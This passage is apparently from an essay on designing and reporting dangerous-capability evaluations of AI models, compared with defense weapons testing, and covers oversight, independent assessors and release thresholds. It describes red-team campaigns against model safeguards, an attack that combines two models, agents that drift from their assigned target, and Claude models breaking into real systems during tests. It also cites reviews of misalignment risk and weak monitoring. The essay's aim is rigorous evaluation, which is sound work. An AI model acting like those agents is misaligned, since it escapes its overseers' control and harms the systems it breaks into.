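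She could make the trials comparable by erasing the agent's notes before each one, but her bound would then apply only to an agent that starts without notes. A better plan is to save the agent's memory after 0, 50 and 100 failures and run many copies from each point. Richard and colleagues similarly recommend repeating runs with the same model version, tools and starting memory to measure how much results vary before looking for a change. Such runs support claims only about the success rate, and its variation, from a stated starting point.

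If behavior changes, testers have to find the cause. They can alter one item in the agent's memory, hold everything else constant, and compare the results with those of an agent with no memory. Deleting a bad item may not fix the problem, because the agent may have copied it into summaries or passed it to other agents.

An agent can also change its objective during a run. If it abandons the assigned server to explore an easier one, the run counts as a failure, but that failure is weak evidence that the agent couldn't have broken into the assigned server.

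### Composability: do safe parts make a safe whole?

Weapons testers usually test parts before the complete system, and don't repeat every test of the parts at each stage. When AI agents work in a team, one agent's output becomes another's input, so an agent may receive inputs that it never received when tested alone.

Even if two models each pass testing separately, those results don't justify a claim about an attacker who has both. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3% of the time from either model alone. Trajectory Labs similarly combined Fable with a weaker model to produce an exploit.

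The evaluator can make a narrower claim about a particular team of models that she tested as a whole, with a stated division of work. If a model is added or replaced, she has to test the team again. She also needs enough runs to distinguish an effect from the variation between runs. According to research cited by Richard and colleagues, that variation was larger than the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents.

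This claim doesn't cover the other models an attacker could use alongside the one tested. Evaluators can't test every pair, but they could at least test each new model together with the strongest freely available one, since any attacker can get that.

### Supervisability: can a person step in?

Human oversight works only if the supervisor understands what the system is doing and has the time and authority to stop it. Richard and colleagues point out that a high approval rate may mean either that the system's recommendations are good or that the officers have stopped checking them. Testers could tell the difference by inserting known bad recommendations and counting how many the officers reject.

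Richard and colleagues list ten narrower claims for the other three groups but none for this one, because it depends on experiments with human supervisors that their study didn't cover. Those experiments matter for evaluators too. In July 2026, AISI had staff responsible for a test but took three days to notice what its agents were doing, and so did not stop the test in time.

### When does a result expire?

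A model's capability can rise after a test even if its weights never change, for example if someone gives it a better debugger or a memory of earlier attempts. Customers with fine-tuning access can also change the weights, and if the developer publishes them, so can anyone with enough computing power.

Cheaper computing raises the risk without any change to the model or its tools. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds one time in 10,000 and costs $20. An attacker with $10,000 can make 500 attempts, which gives a 5% chance of at least one success. If the price falls to $2, the same money buys 5,000 attempts and a 39% chance. The measured success rate per attempt is still correct, but a claim about what an attacker can do with $10,000 is out of date.

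To deal with this kind of aging, DOT&E's manual requires program managers to decide in advance what will trigger new operational testing after fielding, and to monitor the system for changes that call for it. The Department of Defense also requires test plans to list the measures that testers will have to repeat because of new sensors, new data or a changing threat. In dangerous capability evaluations, the equivalent of a new enemy missile is a better method of eliciting what a model can do.

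AI companies have specified in their own frameworks when to retest a model. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's April 2025 framework focused instead on changes after which an earlier report no longer applied, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights.

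A calendar trigger is crude, but it covers progress by outsiders that the developer never announces, which a trigger based on training compute misses completely. None of these rules directly includes the price of running a model, although that price is easy to track. The larger difference from defense is that companies wrote their own triggers and mostly judged for themselves whether a model had met them, while DOT&E reviews the test strategies of the programs it oversees.

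Richard and colleagues recommend stating explicitly the conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for each condition. They also point to medical device regulation, which lets a manufacturer get approval in advance for a limited range of changes. An AI developer could similarly agree beforehand that a new chat window needs no new capability tests but that a new tool for running code does.

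### When can old and new data be pooled?

Suppose an old model failed all 200 of its independent trials and its replacement has failed all 50 of its own. The 50 new trials alone give a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the new model's success rate. Pooling all 250 failures lowers the bound to 1.2%, but this is valid only if the new model is no more capable than the old one, and developers usually release new models because they are better. If the new model's true success rate is 3%, it still has a 22% chance of failing all 50 trials, and the pooled bound would then be much too low.

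A significance test can't settle whether the old trials still apply, because it will never find a difference between no successes in 200 old trials and no successes in 50 new ones. The evaluator could count each old failure as a quarter of a trial, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate. The quarter is a judgment, so she should choose it before seeing the new results and show how the bound changes with other weights.

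Old failures remain good evidence when the old test was at least as favorable to the model as the new conditions. If a model failed with 50 million tokens and a debugger, those failures still count after the developer caps it at 10 million tokens and removes the debugger. They count for much less if the developer instead raises the token limit or adds tools. An old success still shows what the old version can do, which matters as long as attackers can get that version.

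Evaluators can also rerun easier tasks that the old model sometimes completed. If the old model solved 30 of 100 and the new model solves 60, the old model's failures on harder tasks are poor evidence about the new model. Equal scores would support pooling the two models' results but not prove that pooling is valid, because the new model could have improved only at the hard tasks.

### What software testers can do that weapons testers can't

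In some respects, language models suit defense statistics better than weapons do. A missile test usually destroys the missile, no two helmets are exactly alike, and testers can't fly the same sortie twice in exactly the same wind. But an evaluator can make a thousand identical copies of a model, start each from the same state, and change only one condition.

Being able to copy a model also helps with retesting. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the tested system and comparing it with the one in use. Weapons testers could do this only if they kept an old aircraft flying. Suppose switching from last year's tools to this year's raises an old model's score on a set of tasks from 10% to 18%, and a new model's from 25% to 40%. The evaluator can then see that the better tools added 8 percentage points for the old model and 15 for the new one.

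Saved states greatly reduce the number of full runs needed to study a rare step, as in the milestone method. If an agent reaches the last stage of an attack in one run out of twenty, 300 arrivals would take about 6,000 full runs. An evaluator can instead save the agent's state when it first arrives and continue from there 300 times. All 300 continuations would share one history, so she should save states from several arrivals and divide the continuations among them.

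Testers can also record what an agent receives from outside, such as web pages and command results, and replay the run later with the same responses. This helps them find out why a run went wrong. But if the agent makes a request during the replay that it didn't make in the original run, the recording contains no response to it. The recording may also omit something that affected the original run, and the replay won't reproduce it.

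These advantages are greatest for a frozen model with fixed tools in a closed environment, where an evaluator can directly check most of the assumptions about repeated trials and can often make them true. She can't do this for an agent that keeps its memory, searches the live internet and works with other people's models, which is closer to what a capable attacker would use.

Copying a model doesn't produce new tasks or new human participants. An evaluator can't test someone as a novice again once that person has learned the laboratory technique. Companies had also released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published their trial results.

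## Who should judge the evidence, and how should the result be worded?

An evaluator has to choose what counts as one trial, when to stop testing and how much weight to give old data. A developer who makes these choices after seeing the results can nearly always find a combination that looks reassuring. In defense, Congress addressed this problem by assigning the judgment to an office that does not build the systems being tested, and requiring it to judge the test plan before anyone knows the results.

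### Approving the plan first

A contractor builds a major weapon, an agency of one of the armed services runs the operational test, and DOT&E judges both the test and the weapon. By law, the test can't start until the director approves the plan, including its funding, in writing. The director also decides how many units the military buys for testing, so a program can't keep the sample small by supplying too few.

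Approving the test plan early helps because nobody knows yet which plan would make the weapon look better than it is. When Gilmore objected that testers of the LHA-6 would record only the angle of each incoming target, the plan was still a draft, and the Navy could fix it by changing the flight paths. After the test, the same fix would have required flying more targets.

After a test, the director judges the adequacy of the test separately from the performance of the weapon, so a weapon can do well in a test that DOT&E considers too weak to show whether it works. An AI evaluator who did the same would report the result as unresolved if a model showed no dangerous capabilities in an inadequate test. DOT&E can put secret details in a classified version of its report, which members of Congress can read but the public can't.

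### What the staff cuts did

None of these legal powers changed in May 2025, when the defense secretary ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that the law didn't require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, gives the number of authorized civilian positions before and after:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
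| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of weapon programs that DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The number of programs per civilian position still rose, from 3.0 to about 3.8.

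The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they didn't know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Their office has just lost half its positions, which gives them a reason to say this, but GAO itself concludes that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. With five civilian positions for all land warfare, the office can still reject a bad test plan, but only if its staff have time to read the plan closely.

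### Assessors inside AI companies

AI companies have no equivalent of DOT&E, but in 2026 Anthropic began giving outside assessors much more access. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, has worked under several sets of terms. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in September METR (2026) preliminarily assessed how well Mythos 5.1 can do AI research. In October it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

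| Assessment | Main evidence | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, plus a few of METR's own tests | Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version |
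| Risk report on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public facts, but METR could disclose that it had |

The November terms are the best of these for readers, although Anthropic used them to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and list which important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers can't fully check the conclusions but know what is missing. When a company must approve the whole text, readers usually can't tell what the company would have refused to approve.

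Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company can't veto the team's reports. OpenAI also invites outside experts to test its models, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the aim is to validate the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots.

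Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially, which addresses one conflict of interest. But METR works at Anthropic by agreement and has no legal power to reject a test plan or delay a release. It also evaluated models from both OpenAI and Anthropic within a few months in 2026, so its staff could become as overstretched as DOT&E's.

Companies could handle secrets better by borrowing from DOT&E's classified reports and letting a public body with some authority read the unredacted version.

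### When an outsider agrees for a different reason

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training.

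They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing that the risk was low matters as much as the agreement. If good alignment training keeps the risk low, the conclusion might carry over to the next model trained in the same way. If the risk is low only because the model's capability is limited, the conclusion stops applying as soon as a much more capable model arrives. Someone who read only that METR agreed would not know which reason applied.

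The word "low" is also hard to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its claims with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk that models will tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after several cybersecurity incidents. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

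A numerical threshold gives people something more definite to argue about. Anthropic set an early warning threshold for automated AI research at a doubling of the pace of progress, and reported in August that its models hadn't reached it, though with less confidence than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

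For most claims about risk, outsiders have nothing that specific to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about loss of control over AI, where measurement methods are especially unsettled. The problem is less severe for dangerous capability evaluations, since their results can at least be reported with counts.

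### What readers need to know about a clean record

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a standard for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, though most of it would suit cyber tests too. Twenty-three experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies advised on it. A company can follow its checklist when writing a report, and an outsider can use the same checklist to grade one.

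Kaur offers a 22-line template specifically for null results. It overlaps with the STREAM checklist less than one might expect:

| What to report | McCaslin and colleagues | Kaur |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one trial | Only the numbers of test items and runs | Yes |
| Exact number of successes | Only summary statistics, such as the mean | Yes |
| How strongly repeated results resemble each other | No | Yes |
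| Uncertainty | Yes, in any form | Upper bounds with and without a correction for related trials |
| Exact model version and active safeguards | Yes | No |
| Elicitation | In detail | Type of procedure |
| Hit rate on a positive control | No | Yes |
| What result would change the conclusion | Yes, and whether the company fixed it in advance | An evidence threshold, with the costs and prior odds behind it |

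A company should really report everything in the left-hand column, because neither list is enough on its own for weighing a clean record.

McCaslin and colleagues also ask companies to report any notable disagreements over what the results mean, and how long staff had to interpret them before release. If some details could help an attacker, they suggest that the company give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. They grade only the quality of reporting, so a company could get full marks for describing a weak test thoroughly.

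The 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows why Kaur's insistence on exact counts matters. Anthropic reported that on 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that produce such a response is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of them were judged more harmful. The rate per response matters more to users, since they receive responses, and it could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one such response, to 1.2%, if all five responses to each were more harmful.

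In a preliminary audit of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures reported how much related trials resembled each other. The audit is small and concerns harmful answers. Capability results are sometimes reported better. For example, the system card for Mythos 5.1 gives counts for its Firefox and ExploitBench results.

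Dividing the number of runs by the design effect is good enough for planning a test. For a published bound, Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly, because the usual exact formula needs a whole number of independent trials.

### Rewriting a claim from a system card

The September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 includes a result that needs this treatment. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable alone. Counting each request as a trial would give a 95% upper bound of about one success in 2,200 requests.

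But the right trial here is a whole campaign, not a single request. If the 74 hours were one long campaign, the upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. If they were ten independent campaigns of about seven hours each, the bound is 26%. Assuming ten, a fuller version of the claim might read:

> Professional testers ran ten independent campaigns of about seven hours each against Fable 5.1, with its classifiers on and no other model helping. They got no working exploit from it. At 95% confidence, such campaigns succeed less than 26% of the time. With a weaker model's help, testers got a working exploit in four sessions. Testers using the same methods broke a deliberately weakened version of the safeguards in 8 of 10 campaigns. These results do not cover longer campaigns or a stolen copy of the model without classifiers.

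The ten campaigns and the test on weakened safeguards are invented, and the company would have to supply the real figures. The new version is much less impressive than "6,500 requests", but a reader can use it to judge how far to trust the safeguards.

A large denominator can mislead in the same way when a company searches its own records. After finding the fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into a real system during a test, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

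Those four cases served as a positive control, which is good practice. But finding all four only shows, with 95% confidence, that the search would catch at least 47% of such cases. Even that bound is optimistic, because all four came from the same misconfigured setup and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Anthropic could learn more by planting several dozen varied fake incidents in the records and counting how many the search finds.

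### How much evidence is enough?

Even a perfectly worded result leaves open whether to release the model. Kaur derives a threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Releasing makes sense only if

P(dangerous) × cost of a missed danger ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay

where both probabilities take the test results into account. The test has to shift the odds toward "acceptable" by some factor k. Rearranging the inequality gives

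k ≥ (cost of a missed danger / cost of a needless delay) × prior odds that the model is dangerous

Suppose a missed danger would cost $10 billion and a needless delay $50 million, a ratio of 200. Before the test, assessors put the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The evidence must then lower those odds by a factor of at least 200/4 = 50. A 50-fold shift would reduce the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.5%. A 0.5% chance of losing $10 billion costs $50 million on average, the same as the delay.

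The amount of testing this takes depends on how good the test is. In the first three rows here, the test never reports a success for an acceptable model:

| Test | Clean trials needed for a factor of 50 | For a factor of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign that catches 90% of dangerous models | 2 | 3 |
| Campaign that catches 61% | 5 | 7 |
| Campaign that catches 10% | 38 | 59 |
| Single prompt that gets harm from 0.1% of attempts on dangerous models and 0.05% on acceptable ones | 7,819 | 12,420 |

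The right-hand column applies if a missed danger would cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion. With a good test, this tenfold increase in damage adds only one or two campaigns. Assessors who can't agree on the costs may still agree on how much testing to do, provided that the campaigns are independent.

The choice of whose costs to count makes more difference. A company bears most of the cost of a delay but perhaps only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. If the company in this example would lose $500 million of the $10 billion, its own cost ratio is 10 and its threshold is a factor of 2.5. If each campaign catches 61% of dangerous models, one clean campaign would be enough for the company, but the public would need five. Even an honest company that made no arithmetic errors could stop after one, which is a good reason to have someone else set the threshold.

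The formula covers only release and delay, but companies can also add safeguards or release the model only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Each option needs its own estimate of the downsides.

### Do the numbers give false precision?

The $10 billion and the 20% in that example are guesses. Critics can fairly object that multiplying them by a carefully measured hit rate makes the answer look more scientific than it is. The evidence may also be open to interpretation. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence on AI research had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

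Safety engineers answer this objection with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so critics can see which rest on measurement and which on judgment. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assign probabilities to part of a safety case for the claim that a model cannot help with cyberattacks.

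Barrett and colleagues' safety case fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in every component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, they could be only about 70% confident in the conclusion. They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for claims that depend on predicting what attackers will do, and a full safety case has far more than seven components.

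Separate arguments for the same claim can increase confidence in it. If two arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, and their flaws are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound. But a benchmark and a red-team exercise may both understate a model's capability because they used the same weak agent software, in which case the second argument adds little.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible probabilities are hard to get, but that trying to produce them improves the safety case. Anyone who assigns a probability to the claim "our testers tried as hard as a criminal group would" has to ask what budget the testers had and whether they ever ran a positive control. Barrett and colleagues call reasons to doubt such a claim *defeaters* and want outsiders to search for them, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

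They also propose having several language models play a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but they could still be wrong, especially if the models share mistaken assumptions.

A decision made without numbers still relies on guesses. An executive who releases a model because the risk seems "low" has also weighed a danger against a delay, but nobody else can see how. It seems better to publish the measured bounds separately, label the guesses as guesses, and show how the decision changes when they change. If changing the prior from 10% to 30% changes the decision, then the decision depends on judgment, and the company should say whose judgment it is.

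A developer can also make a narrower claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is below a given limit. The second sounds weaker but is easier to support. Standards in aviation and car making specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves.
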